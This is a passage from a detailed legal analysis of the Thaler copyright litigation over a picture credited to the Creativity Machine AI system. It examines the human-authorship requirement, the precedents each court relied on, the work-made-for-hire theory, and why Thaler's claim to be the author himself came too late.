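Millett's first conclusion from this history is that in 1976, and for at least ten years before, "computers were not considered to be capable of acting as authors". The evidence supports this well. Nobody in these documents argued that a computer was an author, and officials who discussed the subject compared computers to typewriters and cameras.

Millett's second conclusion is that the reading of "author" as requiring a human was itself "well-settled". This does not follow from her first. People might have denied that computers were authors because the word meant a human being, or because the computers of the time could not do what authors do. The "inert instrument" passage gives the second reason, which would not apply to a machine that could do those things. To show that the word itself excluded machines, the court needs the 1973 "human agent" rule and the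 examiners' assumption in 1965 that the Office should refuse some computer-made works. Millett cited only the rule.

She also wrote that the inference applied "with double force" because CONTU, the commission Congress had chosen to study the issue, agreed with the Office. CONTU's agreement is good evidence that informed people in the 1970s saw nothing strange in the Office's view. But CONTU reached its conclusion after Congress voted, so its agreement can't show that Congress adopted that conclusion. The Department of Justice left CONTU out of its argument to the Supreme Court and relied on the 1966 report and the 1973 Compendium.

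In 1976, nearly everyone in copyright probably took for granted that an author was human. It is more doubtful that this meaning was "well-settled" in the sense of *Sackett*. A meaning usually becomes settled after people dispute it and courts or agencies resolve the dispute the same way for years, but hardly anyone had disputed this one. Abbott argued that Thaler's was the first case in which the Office had published its rejection of an AI-generated work. If he is right, Congress had no such decision to approve in 1976. The evidence supports a reading that the text already favors, but it is probably too weak to establish one alone. Millett used it in roughly that way, writing that the Office's rule "reinforces the natural meaning" of the statute.

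### The charge of deference by another route

For forty years, federal judges often had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even when they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. Millett cited the decision and promised to "exercise independent judgment".

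Abbott accused her of breaking the promise. He argued that a court that may not defer to the Office directly should not presume that Congress "silently deferred to prior agency interpretations of a predecessor statute", because, he suggested, the court would adopt the agency's reading either way. He made this charge in his reply, after the Department of Justice had filed its brief, so the Department did not answer it.

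A judge who defers to an agency lets it choose among the possible meanings of a statute. When a judge instead infers that Congress adopted the agency's reading, the judge is deciding what Congress meant, and uses that earlier reading as evidence of how people then understood the word, much like a dictionary of the period. Suppose the Copyright Office had announced in 2025 that machines can be authors. Under the old practice of deference, a court that found the statute unclear might have had to accept the new reading. Under Millett's inference, the announcement would change nothing, because the relevant evidence is what the Office had said before Congress passed the Act.

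Abbott's objection does show why the word "well-settled" matters. If a court could find a settled meaning in any line of an agency's manual, agencies would regain much of the influence that *Loper Bright* took from them, through documents the public never had a chance to comment on. The inference is legitimate only if the evidence shows a common understanding that Congress likely shared. That is a good reason to be strict about the Compendium, but it does not make the inference a form of deference.

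### Silence about "employee" and silence about "author"

Abbott's best precedent is *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), in which the Supreme Court had to decide what "employee" means in the 1976 Act's definition of a work made for hire. The Act does not define that word either. One side argued that Congress, by leaving it undefined, had meant to keep the meaning from a line of cases under the 1909 Act. The Court rejected the argument, remarking that ordinarily "Congress' silence is just that—silence". Abbott argued that Congress's silence about "author" is no more informative. Nothing he or Millett quoted shows a member of Congress endorsing or even mentioning the "human agent" rule.

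The precedent helps him less than the quotation suggests. The Court wrote that relying on silence was "particularly misplaced" in *Reid* because the text and structure of the definition supported a different reading. Abbott claimed the same about "author", but his claim depends on his reading of the Act's definitions, which has its own problems. The Court in *Reid* also gave "employee" its established meaning in the general law of employment, because it presumed that Congress adopts the settled meaning of the legal terms it uses. So it accepted the kind of inference Millett made, and refused only to base that inference on a line of cases that the text contradicted. If the Act's text did favor machine authors, as Abbott contends, a sentence in a staff manual could not have justified Millett's reading.

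## Comparing the ruling with earlier court decisions

Millett discussed earlier decisions about who can be an author in only one paragraph. Howell had relied on them much more heavily, and Abbott told the Supreme Court that its own precedents favored Thaler. Four cases come up repeatedly in the dispute. They concerned a photograph, a book of revelations, a garden and pictures a monkey took of itself.

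The weight of each case depends partly on whether the court's words about human authors were a holding or a dictum. A holding is a point the court had to decide to reach its result, and lower courts must follow it. A dictum is a remark the court could have left out. The D.C. Circuit must follow the Supreme Court's holdings but may disagree with other appeals courts.

### The four cases

The oldest of these decisions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884). Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer, made a portrait of Oscar Wilde in 1882, and Burrow-Giles produced 85,000 copies of it. The copyright statute already covered photographs, but the company argued that Congress had no power to include them, because the Constitution allows copyright only for the "writings" of "authors" and a photograph merely reproduces whatever is in front of the camera.

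In Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony (1884), the Supreme Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". It held that Congress could protect photographs that represent the author's "original intellectual conceptions". Sarony was the author of his photograph of Oscar Wilde because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light. The justices plainly assumed that authors are people, and described copyright as a man's exclusive right to what "his own genius or intellect" produces. But nobody had claimed that the camera was the author, so they did not have to decide whether a nonhuman could be one.

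In the second case, *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra*, both sides believed that celestial beings had written the disputed book. A law journal note on the decision (Rbee, 1998) recounts how a psychiatrist and his circle put questions to the beings, who supposedly spoke through one of his patients. The Urantia Foundation published the answers in 1955. In 1990 a reader, Kristen Maaherra, copied the whole text onto computer disks and gave them away. When the foundation sued her, she argued that a book with no human author could not be copyrighted.

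The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for the foundation in 1997. It remarked that the copyright laws "do not expressly require 'human' authorship", but added that "some element of human creativity must have occurred" for this book to qualify for copyright. It found that creativity in the questions people had asked and in how those questions had shaped the text, so it did not have to decide whether a work with no human creativity could be copyrighted.

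The artist Chapman Kelley created a wildflower garden in Chicago's Grant Park. He sued the Chicago Park District under the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, which lets some artists object when others damage or alter their work. In 2011 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against him. The Center for Art Law's *VLA fils an amicus brief in support of Kelley* (2011) reported the judges' reasoning that gardens "are planted and cultivated, not authored", and that a living garden is too changeable to be fixed. The judges also stated that "[a]uthors of copyrightable works must be human". Kelley had planned the planting, but they thought the garden's form came from the forces of nature.

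The last case, *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), concerned photographs that a crested macaque had taken of himself. The Ninth Circuit held that animals cannot sue under the Copyright Act. According to Howell, it did not decide whether the photographs had a copyright. The court wrote that words in the Act such as "children" and "widow" "imply humanity and necessarily exclude animals". Millett later drew the same inference from section 203. The example of companies weakens the inference here too, since they have no children or widows but can sue for infringement.

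| Case | Supposed nonhuman source | Who won | Must an author be human? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Burrow-Giles* (1884) | A camera | The photographer | Assumed |
| *Urantia* (1997) | Celestial beings | The foundation claiming copyright | Implied |
| *Kelley* (2011) | The forces of nature | The park district | Held |
| *Naruto* (2018) | A monkey | The people the monkey's suit accused | Implied |

Millett made the same distinction among the three modern cases, writing that the Seventh Circuit had "squarely held" that authors must be human and that the Ninth had "strongly implied" it. "Squarely" slightly overstates the Seventh Circuit's holding, because Kelley was human, nobody had named the flowers as authors, and the court had a second reason for ruling against him. But the judges did use the rule to decide the case, so it was more than a passing remark.

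She quoted the *Urantia* court's statement that an author must be a "worldly entity", which is a poor choice because a computer is as worldly as a person. The court's sentence about human creativity would have supported her argument better.

The Department of Justice described *Urantia* less accurately. It listed the case among those in which appeals courts had "rejected efforts to obtain copyright in works allegedly authored by nonhumans", but the foundation won, on the basis of a modest human contribution. Rbee criticized the Ninth Circuit for passing over the trial judge's finding that the celestial beings, not their followers, had determined which questions to consider. The case therefore offers some hope to people who contribute a little to a machine's work, but Thaler had not told the Office of any such contribution.

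### What the precedents do in each opinion

Millett had already concluded from the statute that an author must be human before she discussed *Kelley*, *Urantia* and *Naruto* on page 21 of her 24-page opinion. She cited them in answering Thaler's complaint that this rule leaves works made with AI unprotected. She wrote that courts had said more than once that authors must be human, and that since 1976 Congress had not amended the Act to allow AI authors. Congress's inaction "might well be taken to be an acquiescence" in the courts' reading, she wrote.

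Millett's inference about the Office's views before 1976 at least relied on a statute Congress had passed containing the disputed word, but this argument relies only on Congress's inaction. The Supreme Court's remark in *Reid* that silence is usually just silence therefore applies more strongly here. The earliest of her three cases also dates from 1997, so Congress could not have acquiesced in any of them during the Act's first two decades.

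Millett took the phrase about acquiescence from *White-Smith Music Publishing Co. v. Apollo Co.*, which held in 1908 that player-piano rolls did not infringe the copyright in the music. Congress changed that rule the next year, which shows that it can respond quickly to a copyright decision it dislikes, but also that a court can be wrong about what Congress has accepted.

She had better evidence that Congress knew of the issue. A House task force's December 2024 report covered AI and intellectual property, and in January 2025 the Copyright Office recommended that Congress leave the law on AI-generated work unchanged. But Congress was still studying the question, so it had not clearly accepted an answer. The acquiescence argument is therefore weak, though the ruling would stand without it.

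Her opinion makes even less use of *Burrow-Giles*. She noted that the examiner had cited it, and otherwise used it only as an example of copyright law expanding to protect a new technology. She stressed that such changes had come "at Congress's direction".

Howell also began with the text. She concluded from dictionaries that an author must be capable of "intellectual, creative, or artistic labor", but relied on history and precedent to show that the author must be human. She pointed out that the 1909 Act had let a "person" secure copyright. This is weaker evidence than she thought, because the law often treats companies as persons too. She also wrote that the Supreme Court had "consistently recognized" the human-authorship requirement, citing *Burrow-Giles*, *Mazer v. Stein* (1954) and *Goldstein v. California* (1973). It would be more accurate to say that the Court had assumed the requirement,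 because none of the three cases involved a nonhuman author.

The closest match to Thaler's case is *Oliver v. St. Germain Foundation* (1941), which Howell mentioned in passing and Millett did not cite. A man sued someone for copying letters that he said a spirit named Phylos the Thibetan had dictated to him, and a California trial court found no infringement. Like Thaler, he had credited the content to a nonhuman source, and he did not accuse the defendant of copying his own style or arrangement. In a similar case in 2000, a New York court upheld the copyright in a book that a woman believed a "Voice" had dictated, because she and two other people had revised and edited her notes.

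Howell had better support for her statement that Thaler could cite no case in which a court had recognized copyright in a work originating with a nonhuman. These decisions all support requiring a human author, but few contain a holding on the point and none concerned a machine that was said to have worked alone, so Millett was wise to rest her ruling on the statute.

### Is originality enough?

Abbott read the Supreme Court's decisions differently. He began with *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991). In that case, the Court refused copyright to the alphabetical listings in a telephone directory because they lacked originality, however much work they had taken to compile. The Court wrote that the "sine qua non of copyright is originality" and that the required level of creativity is "extremely low". In his petition, Abbott turned this into the claim that originality is the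 "only" sine qua non, and accused the Copyright Office of substituting humanity for originality.

Thaler added the word "only". *Feist* calls originality the sine qua non of copyright, which means that a work must be original but may have to meet other requirements too. For example, it must be fixed. *Feist* also defines an original work as one "independently created by the author", so a court still has to decide who or what can be an author.

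The Department of Justice did not discuss *Feist* in its brief, but it did cite *Kelley*, which provides a good answer. The trial judge had found the garden unoriginal because Kelley was not the first person to arrange wildflowers in ellipses. In a commentary, the law professor Randal Picker (2011) explained that the Seventh Circuit corrected this mistake, since originality requires only that the artist did not copy. Kelley's claim still failed even though the garden was original.

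### Does the method of creation matter?

Abbott next cited *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands* (2017), about the decoration on cheerleading uniforms. Copyright does not cover the useful parts of a garment, so the Court had to say when the decoration can be considered separately. It held that a judge should look at how people perceive the garment and its decoration, "not how or why they were designed". Abbott conceded that the Court was interpreting specific language about useful articles, but argued that the principle applies to any artwork. On his view, the Office may not consider how someone made a picture.

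The Department of Justice replied that a test for separating decoration from clothing has nothing to do with whether an "author" can be a machine. That is correct, and Abbott's reading has another problem. Suppose one person sketches a bridge and another traces the sketch so well that the drawings look identical. Only the sketch is original, and a court can find that out only by asking how each person made their drawing. If *Star Athletica* barred that inquiry, judges could not apply the originality test that Abbott took from *Feist*.

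In *Burrow-Giles*, the justices examined how Sarony had composed the portrait and wrote that a photographer who sues should have to prove such facts of "intellectual production, of thought, and conception". This contradicts Abbott's claim, in his reply, that the case also requires courts to ignore the means of production.

Abbott also quoted the decision as if the U.S. Supreme Court had protected the photograph even though it was a "mere mechanical reproduction" of an object. Those words come from the Court's summary of the lithographic company's argument. The justices answered that this "may be true" of ordinary photographs, which would then have no protection, and added, "On the question as thus stated we decide nothing." The Department of Justice made a milder version of the same mistake when it quoted "merely mechanical" from that summary as if the Court itself were contrasting such work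 with Sarony's art.

### Would the rule endanger photographs?

The Supreme Court did not decide in *Burrow-Giles* whether an ordinary snapshot qualifies for copyright, but later courts have readily protected photographs. Abbott cited decisions protecting plain product shots of a vodka bottle and an amateur's picture of a terrorism suspect's arrest. A New York judge wrote in 2005 that a person can make a worthwhile photograph "by being at the right place at the right time".

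Abbott also cited older cases about accidents. In 1951 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, wrote that a copyist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accidental variation "as his and copyright it". Abbott asked why someone who uses AI must control the result if luck is no obstacle for photographers and copyists. He wrote that if Thaler took photographs at random all day, Thaler would be the author of every one, and warned that consistent enforcement of the Office's rule would "spell the end of copyright protection for many photographs".

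The Department of Justice answered that nobody in these cases had named the camera as the sole author. The photographer of the vodka bottle, for instance, had made decisions about lighting, shading, angle and background. This defeats the objection to Millett's ruling. Every photographer Abbott mentioned was a person who claimed to have taken the picture, and the human-authorship requirement threatens only photographs that nobody can claim to have taken.

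Because courts ask so little of photographers, the comparison raises a fair question about how much control the Office demands from people who say they created something with AI. Thaler's case did not present that question because he had named the machine as the author.

### What the Constitution means by "Authors"

Millett left open the Office's argument that the Constitution itself requires a human author. She cited an opinion in which John Roberts, now the Chief Justice, wrote that judges should decide no more than a case requires.

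The unanswered question of whether the Constitution also requires a human author matters most to Congress. If only the statute requires one, Congress can change the rule by amending the Act. If the word "Authors" in the Constitution means human beings, an ordinary statute passed under the copyright power could not extend copyright to a machine's work. Supporters of such protection would then need a constitutional amendment or a law based on a different power of Congress.

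In the *Trade-Mark Cases* (1879), which the Copyright Office cited against Thaler, the Supreme Court struck down federal trademark laws because a trademark need not be the product of intellectual labor. Congress later protected trademarks under its power to regulate commerce instead. It is uncertain whether Congress could protect machine-made pictures the same way, because courts might see that as a way around the limits of the copyright power.

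*Burrow-Giles* matters more here than in the dispute over the statute, because the justices were interpreting the Constitution. Their references to genius, intellect and "the ideas in the mind of the author" favor the Office. But they also rejected a narrow reading of "writings" and let Congress protect an art the framers had never seen. In *Goldstein* the Court later said it reads the clause's terms "with the reach necessary to reflect the broad scope of constitutional principles". Abbott quoted that line in favor of a broad reading of the Act, but the line concerns how far Congress may go.

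The language of these cases probably favors the Office, though no justice who wrote it had a machine author in mind. In the Supreme Court, the Department of Justice used *Burrow-Giles* only as evidence of the ordinary meaning of "author" in the statute. Millett wrote that accommodating new technology is a job for Congress. This suggests she thought Congress could act, but she did not rule that the Constitution would allow it.

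## Deciding whether an employer can claim a machine's work

Thaler drew two arguments from the rule on works made for hire. The first was that companies can be authors, so an author need not be human. This argument concerns the meaning of "author" and would help anyone who owns an AI system. The second was that the Creativity Machine was in effect his employee, which would make him the author of its picture. That argument depends on his relation to the machine.

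### How the rule works

Section 101 of the Copyright Act, *Definitions*, sets out two ways a work can be made for hire. The first is that an employee prepares it "within the scope of his or her employment". The second is that someone commissions it for one of nine listed uses, such as a contribution to a magazine, part of a film, a translation or an atlas, and both sides sign a document calling it a work made for hire.

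A standalone picture is not on the list, so a commissioned portrait is not a work made for hire, even if the painter signs a contract that calls it one. Thaler described his picture only as "2-D artwork" and mentioned none of the listed uses. He therefore probably couldn't have claimed it as a commissioned work, whatever the machine's legal status, and would have had to claim it as the work of an employee. Neither court relied on this point.

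Under section 201(b), printed in the U.S. Code's *Ownership of copyright* (2001), the employer "is considered the author for purposes of this title", and it owns all the rights unless the two sides have agreed otherwise in a signed document. Such an agreement can change only who owns the rights. If a newspaper agrees that a staff cartoonist will own the copyright in a cartoon, the newspaper is still the cartoon's legal author, so the fixed term of 95 or 120 years applies.

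The Supreme Court defined "employee" in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989). A Washington organization that campaigned for homeless people had paid a sculptor, James Earl Reid, to make a statue, and both claimed the copyright. The Court held that "employee" has its usual meaning in the law of agency, the general law on when one person acts for another. The main question is whether the hiring party had the right to control how the worker produced the result.

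To decide whether a worker is an employee, judges weigh a list of factors, none of which is decisive alone. They ask who supplies the tools, where the work happens, how long the relationship lasts and whether the hiring party can assign more projects. They also ask how the hiring party pays the worker, whether it provides employee benefits and how it treats the worker for tax purposes. Reid had used his own tools in his own studio for less than two months. The organization had told him a good deal about how the statue should look, but the Court held that he was not its employee.

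### Companies as authors

Millett recounted that Thaler told the Review Board that "non-human, artificial persons such as companies can already be authors under this doctrine". On appeal, his lawyers Abbott and Lamoureux (2024) complained in *Appellant's Reply Brief* that the Office had never explained why the law protects a work made by "a legal fiction", meaning a company, but not one made by an AI system.

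Millett accepted that companies and governments can be authors in law, but she reasoned that under section 201(b) the employer is only "considered" the author. On her reading, a human creates the work, and the rights then "transfer instantaneously, as a matter of law" to whoever hired that person. If Congress had wanted companies to be authors in the full sense, she argued, it would have written that those who hire creators "are the author".

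The decisions the two sides cited fit her account, because people made the works in all of them. Millett cited *Warren v. Fox Family Worldwide* (2003), in which a composer had written music for a television series and the production company was the author. She also cited *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), in which a private publisher had prepared notes to Georgia's statutes under a work-for-hire agreement that made a state commission the author. Georgia still lost, because the Supreme Court held that lawmakers cannot have copyright in what they produce in their official duties. Abbott added *Marvel Characters v. Kirby* (2013), about comics that the artist Jack Kirby had drawn. He wrote, correctly, that courts have called nonhumans authors "without controversy", but none of these courts had to consider a work that no person had made.

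Her description of a transfer is not quite accurate. Under section 201(a) a new copyright belongs to the author, and under section 201(b) the employer counts as the author, so the employee never owns the copyright. The Department of Justice described the rule more accurately as one about "initial vesting of ownership". This helps Thaler slightly. The creator doesn't have to own the copyright before the employer can, so a machine's inability to own property does not by itself defeat an employer's claim.

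Thaler's best evidence on this point comes from *Reid*. After deciding that the sculptor was not an employee, the Supreme Court added that the organization "nevertheless may be a joint author" of the statue. Abbott quoted this as proof that an organization can be an author. The argument is stronger than he made it, because any authorship the organization had could not have come from employing Reid. But the organization had supplied the statue's base, which it could have made only through people. The Court also left joint authorship to the trial judge and did not discuss whether an organization can contribute anything without a person doing the work.

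### How much depends on the word "considered"

Millett wrote that the word "considered" is critical in section 201(b), and that Congress had avoided using "author" by itself for nonhuman entities. That claim can be checked against two passages in the statute.

Abbott used the definition of a "United States work" against Judge Millett's reading because it refers to film companies as authors without the word "considered". But under the phrase she was interpreting, an employer is considered the author "for purposes of this title", and the title includes that definition. Once section 201(b) has given a film company that status, Congress can call the company an author elsewhere in the title without repeating "considered". Congress also added the definition after 1976, so it is weak evidence of what the original drafters meant.

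The other is the 1909 Act, under which the word "author" "shall include an employer in the case of works made for hire". Abbott and Lamoureux cited the Act to argue that companies have been authors for more than a century, but did not quote this clause. It would have helped them, because it is close to the wording Millett thought Congress would have used if it had meant companies to be authors.

The word "considered" probably matters less than Millett believed. Congress replaced "include" with it in 1976, but the employer took the author's place under both statutes, so the two phrases are more likely different ways of writing the same rule. Millett could reply that Congress changed the wording because it wanted to stop treating employers as true authors, but none of the opinions or briefs cites evidence of that purpose.

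The clause also complicates her argument that "author" had a settled human meaning before 1976, because the statute then in force expressly extended the word to employers, including companies. The Office's 1973 rule avoids this problem. It required a work to have its "origin" in a human agent but did not require the legal author to be human. An article by a newspaper's staff reporter satisfies that rule even though the newspaper is its legal author.

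Millett's conclusion holds even without the word "considered". Under both statutes, a company becomes an author only "in the case of" a work made for hire, because somebody else made the work. This answers the argument about companies, because their status shows that the Act's legal author can be nonhuman, but not that a work can begin without a human creator. It does not settle whether the maker could be a machine, the question Thaler's employment argument raised directly.

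### The machine as an employee

Abbott argued that the Creativity Machine was an employee "solely for purposes of" the work-made-for-hire rule, so nobody would have to give it a minimum wage or any other employment right. He wrote that Thaler had "total control" over the machine, which is more control than *Reid* requires. The complaint by Brown Neri Smith & Khan had similarly argued that Thaler built the machine, that it operated only at his direction, and that the picture existed only because of his investment.

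That complaint also conceded that an AI system is "neither a legal employee nor an independent contractor capable of executing a contract", but argued that it "functionally behaves" like one. On appeal, the Office's lawyers quoted only the concession and argued that Thaler had given up the theory. Abbott and Lamoureux fairly objected that this left out half the sentence. They explained that "legal employee" referred to labor law, and that "employee" can mean something different in copyright. Millett rejected the theory on its merits and did not hold the concession against Thaler.

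However, the explanation does not fix the theory, because the Court in *Reid* took the meaning of "employee" from agency law, which deals with relations between persons, rather than creating a special copyright meaning based on function. So a machine that is only "functionally" an employee is not clearly an employee in the sense the Court adopted.

Thaler's lawyers relied on *Horror Inc. v. Miller*, a 2021 decision about the screenplay for *Friday the 13th*, to argue that "employee" means different things in copyright and labor law. The screenwriter belonged to a union and counted as an employee under labor law, but the court applied *Reid* and held that he was not an employee for copyright purposes. The case does support that distinction, but it does little to show that a machine can be an employee, because the copyright meaning was the narrower one in that case.

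A deeper problem with Thaler's use of the *Reid* factors is that they do not help a judge tell a worker from a tool. They are meant for deciding whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor. If a judge applied them to a photographer's camera, several would favor calling it an employee, because the photographer supplies the equipment, chooses where it operates, keeps it for years and can assign it additional projects. The factors about pay, benefits and tax would reveal the mistake, but Abbott and Lamoureux did not list them.

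Thaler's claim of control also seems inconsistent with his statement to the Copyright Office that the machine created the picture "autonomously". An employer needs the right to control how an employee works but can choose not to use it, so both statements could be true. Still, the more strongly Thaler asserted control, the more the machine looked like an instrument rather than an employee.

The complaint's more interesting argument is about why the work-made-for-hire rule has limits. Citing a 1989 law review article by Anne Marie Hill, Thaler argued that courts limit the rule to protect human authors, who might otherwise lose copyrights they never agreed to sell. Congress required a signed document for commissioned works for the same reason. On this view, neither limit serves a purpose when the creator is a machine, because a machine has no rights to lose.

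This is a reasonable account of why the limits exist, but it does not follow that courts may drop them. If the law no longer required an employee, a contract or a signature, the rule would be that whoever owns a machine is the author of what it makes. Congress could enact that rule, but it would not be a rule about employment.

### Four reasons for rejecting the theory

The Review Board, the two courts and the government's lawyers all rejected the idea that the machine was an employee, each mainly for a different reason.

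The Board reasoned that both routes in section 101 depend on a binding agreement, which a machine cannot make. This is plainly right for commissioned works, because the section requires a signed document. It is less obvious for employees, since the section does not mention a contract there and under *Reid* judges must look at the whole relationship. The Board also reasoned that the rule on works made for hire determines who owns a work, not whether copyright protects it. That part of its letter is reproduced in *No Copyright in AI-Created Works, Says Copyright Office*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

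Howell's main reason was close to the Board's second one. She held that the rule's provisions "presuppose that an interest exists to be claimed". The machine's picture had never had a copyright, so an employer had nothing to claim. In a footnote, she added that the section's phrase "his or her employment" clearly covers only human employees. She also wrote there that a machine could not agree and exchange signatures, as the commission route requires.

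Millett relied on section 102(a) of the Act, which protects only "original works of authorship". That condition applies to every work, including those made for hire, and she had already concluded that "authorship" refers to human beings. An employee who creates a work for hire must therefore be human. This is the only one of the four reasons that is part of the appeal court's ruling.

The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that a nonhuman creator can neither enter "an employment relationship" nor sign an agreement about a particular work. This argument is better than the Board's because it does not depend on every employee having a formal contract. The Office's lawyers had made a similar point in the appeals court, but Millett did not adopt it.

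Two hypothetical changes in the law help show which reasons are independent. A court or Congress could decide that a machine can be an author, even though machines still have no legal capacity. Or Congress could let AI systems make contracts and take jobs while still requiring authors to be human.

| Main reason | Given by | If a machine could be an author | If a machine could contract and take a job |
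|---|---|---|---|
| A machine cannot make a contract | Review Board | Survives | Fails |
| There is no copyright to claim | Howell | Fails | Survives |
| Every work needs a human creator, including work for hire | Millett | Fails | Survives |
| A machine cannot enter employment or sign an agreement | Department of Justice | Survives | Fails |

Howell's and Millett's reasons both depend on the human-authorship requirement, while the Board's and the Department's depend on the machine's lack of legal capacity. Thaler would have had to refute both pairs of reasons to win as an employer. On its own, Millett's reason would be the most useful to the Office, because it prevents any copyright from arising. The Department's would defeat only the claim of employment, so Thaler could still argue that he owned the copyright because he owned the machine.

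Howell's footnote about "his or her" is the only argument that would still hold after both changes, because it concerns the meaning of "employee", not the meaning of "author" or the machine's legal capacity. It also avoids the difficulty that companies caused for other parts of the courts' reasoning, because although the law treats companies as authors, a company that works for another company is its contractor, not its employee. But two pronouns are weak evidence, and a court willing to overlook the statute's references to an author's "widow" and "children" would probably overlook them too.

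### One picture, made twice

Suppose a games company publishes a picture of a dragon in 2026, and a member of its staff, an illustrator, drew it. A lawyer would work out the copyright in this order:

1. A human being created an original work, because the illustrator drew the dragon and did not copy it.
2. The illustrator is an employee. The company provides the office and equipment, assigns the projects, pays a salary and withholds tax.
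3. Drawing dragons is part of the job. A landscape that the illustrator painted at home for pleasure would not be.
4. The company is considered the author under section 201(b). It owns the copyright from the start, and the illustrator does not have to sign anything.
5. The copyright lasts until the end of 2121, which is 95 years after publication.

Now suppose the company's AI system generated the same dragon, and nobody at the company claims any creative contribution. Under Millett's ruling, the company's claim fails at step 1 because no human created the work, so the picture has no copyright.

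Steps 2 to 5 still matter to someone who thinks the ruling is wrong, so suppose a court ignored step 1. At step 2, the AI system is not an employee. The company provides its equipment and assigns its projects, but it pays the system no salary, withholds no tax and has no agreement with it, because the system cannot make one. Since the system has no job, there is nothing to decide at step 3. At step 4, the company is not considered the author, and the copyright would belong to the system, which cannot own property. The 95-year term at step 5 is unavailable because the picture is not a work made for hire. Even if the law did not require a human author, the company would need another theory to claim the picture.

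If a competitor printed both dragons on T-shirts, the company could sue over the illustrator's but not over the machine's. Yet its applications to register the two might look the same, because in each the company could name itself as the author and answer "Yes" to the question about work made for hire. Abbott and Lamoureux pointed out that the Office's form has no question about who actually made such a work, and they took this as a sign that the maker need not be human. A simpler explanation is that the form is meant to record the legal author, which is the employer. But the omission makes the rule hard to enforce, because an examiner who saw only the two forms could not tell which dragon a human had made. By answering "Yes" for the machine's dragon, the company would be falsely telling the Office that an employee had drawn it.

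## Deciding whether the machine's maker can claim to be the author

Thaler's remaining argument was that he had made the picture himself, using the Creativity Machine as a tool. That would have met the human-authorship requirement without treating the machine as an author or an employee. Millett did not decide whether he was right. She held that he had lost the right to make the argument, first by not raising it with the Copyright Office and then by not properly contesting the finding that he had not.

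### What Thaler said about his own part

Thaler described his role to the Copyright Office in his application and two requests for reconsideration. His lawyers described it to the district court in January 2023, in Abbott, Lamoureux and Neri's *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment and Brief in Support Thereof* (2023). They described it to the appeal court a year later, in the *Thaler Appellants Opening Brief* (2024). Two filings in the Supreme Court followed.

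| Date | Document | Thaler's part in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | Application | Owns the machine, which created the picture "autonomously" |
| September 2019 | First request for reconsideration | Owns the machine and "was also the AI's user and programmer" |
| May 2020 | Second request | The same |
| January 2023 | District court motion | "provided instructions and directed his AI to create the Work" |
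| January 2024 | Appeal brief | Created and operated the machine, which acted "at his direction and under his control" |
| October 2025 | Supreme Court petition | Built, used, owned and directed the machine, but disclaimed a "traditional authorial contribution" |
| February 2026 | Supreme Court reply | Made "non-traditional and indirect creative contributions" by building and using the machine |

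The Office had only the first three documents when it issued its final refusal in February 2022. In his June 2022 complaint, Thaler stated for the first time that the machine operated only at his direction. He first mentioned instructions in the motion.

Thaler's lawyers later overstated what he had first told the Office. The *Thaler Appellants Opening Brief* quotes the form as listing him as the "creator of the Creativity Machine". In the petition, Abbott wrote that Thaler had explained in the application that he was the machine's user and programmer. Neither description is on the form that the Department of Justice filed with the administrative record. On that form, Thaler claims only to own the machine.

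Thaler's lawyers also changed their account of where the picture came from. In 2023 Abbott, Lamoureux and Neri told Judge Howell that it "owes its origin" to the Creativity Machine. In 2025 Abbott used a very similar sentence, citing the same treatise, to say that it "owes its origin" to Thaler, and added that nobody disputed this.

### Why the argument came too late

Thaler had told the Copyright Office that his claim rested on owning the machine. Judge Howell rejected his 2023 account because he was "asserting new facts" that "directly contradict the administrative record", words the Department of Justice later quoted.

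This follows from two rules. First, as the law firm Paul, Weiss' article *AI-Generated Artwork and Copyright Ownership* explains, the court could consider only the administrative record, which did not include the new statements about instructions. Second, people who challenge an agency's decision must normally have raised their objection with the agency first, a rule the Supreme Court applied in *United States v. L.A. Tucker Truck Lines* (1952). The law firm Akin Gump attributed Howell's decision partly to this second rule, since Thaler had not presented his controlling role to the Office.

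The rules are stricter than in an ordinary lawsuit because the court is reviewing the Copyright Office's decision. If Thaler had told the examiner in 2019 that he gave the machine instructions, the examiner could have asked what they were, compared them with the picture and decided whether they contained any creative choices. Howell could do none of this because she was not holding a trial. She also could not call the Office unreasonable for not accepting a claim that nobody had made to it.

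The Office has to stand by its original reasons, so it would be unfair to let Thaler replace his original facts.

Courts sometimes excuse a failure to raise an argument with the agency. In *Sims v. Apfel* (2000), the Supreme Court let a woman seeking disability benefits raise issues in court that she had not raised with the agency's appeals council. The lead opinion stressed that the agency's own officials are supposed to investigate such claims, so the process is not a contest between two sides. Copyright registration is not a contest either, so Thaler could have made a similar argument. But copyright examiners generally accept the facts that applicants state and do not look for others. The exception also would have excused only his failure to raise an argument, and he was missing facts as well.

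Thaler's lawyers, Abbott, Lamoureux and Neri, tried to shift the responsibility to the Office, writing in the motion that it could have told him to list himself as the author. The Office came fairly close to doing so in March 2020, when it pointed out that he had given no evidence of creative input by a person. But it could hardly have advised him to name himself while he was insisting that the machine had worked autonomously.

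### The single sentence on appeal

The party bringing an appeal has to identify and explain each mistake it alleges, so that the other side can respond and the judges do not have to build a party's case themselves. Millett found that Thaler had answered Howell's finding with "only a single sentence", which attributed the finding to "a misunderstanding of the record below". She called this a "bare and conclusory assertion", which does not preserve an argument for the court to decide. The phrase comes from *Abdullah v. Obama*, a 2014 decision by the same court in a Guantánamo detainee's case.

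This was a little harsh, because the *Thaler Appellants Opening Brief* follows the sentence with more than a page about the record, which gives reasons, even if they are not good ones. Thaler's lawyers quoted the passage calling him the machine's user and programmer, and argued that the Office had always known he created and operated it. They also explained that "autonomous" means only that a machine does something that would otherwise require thought, not that it is "magical or intergalactic".

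But the passage has serious gaps. It cites no legal authority on how much an applicant must tell an agency, and its first evidence is the misquotation from the form. It also concedes that Thaler "did not make the sort of contribution" that would traditionally make a person an author. A more generous court might have held he had preserved the point, but it would probably still have agreed with Howell.

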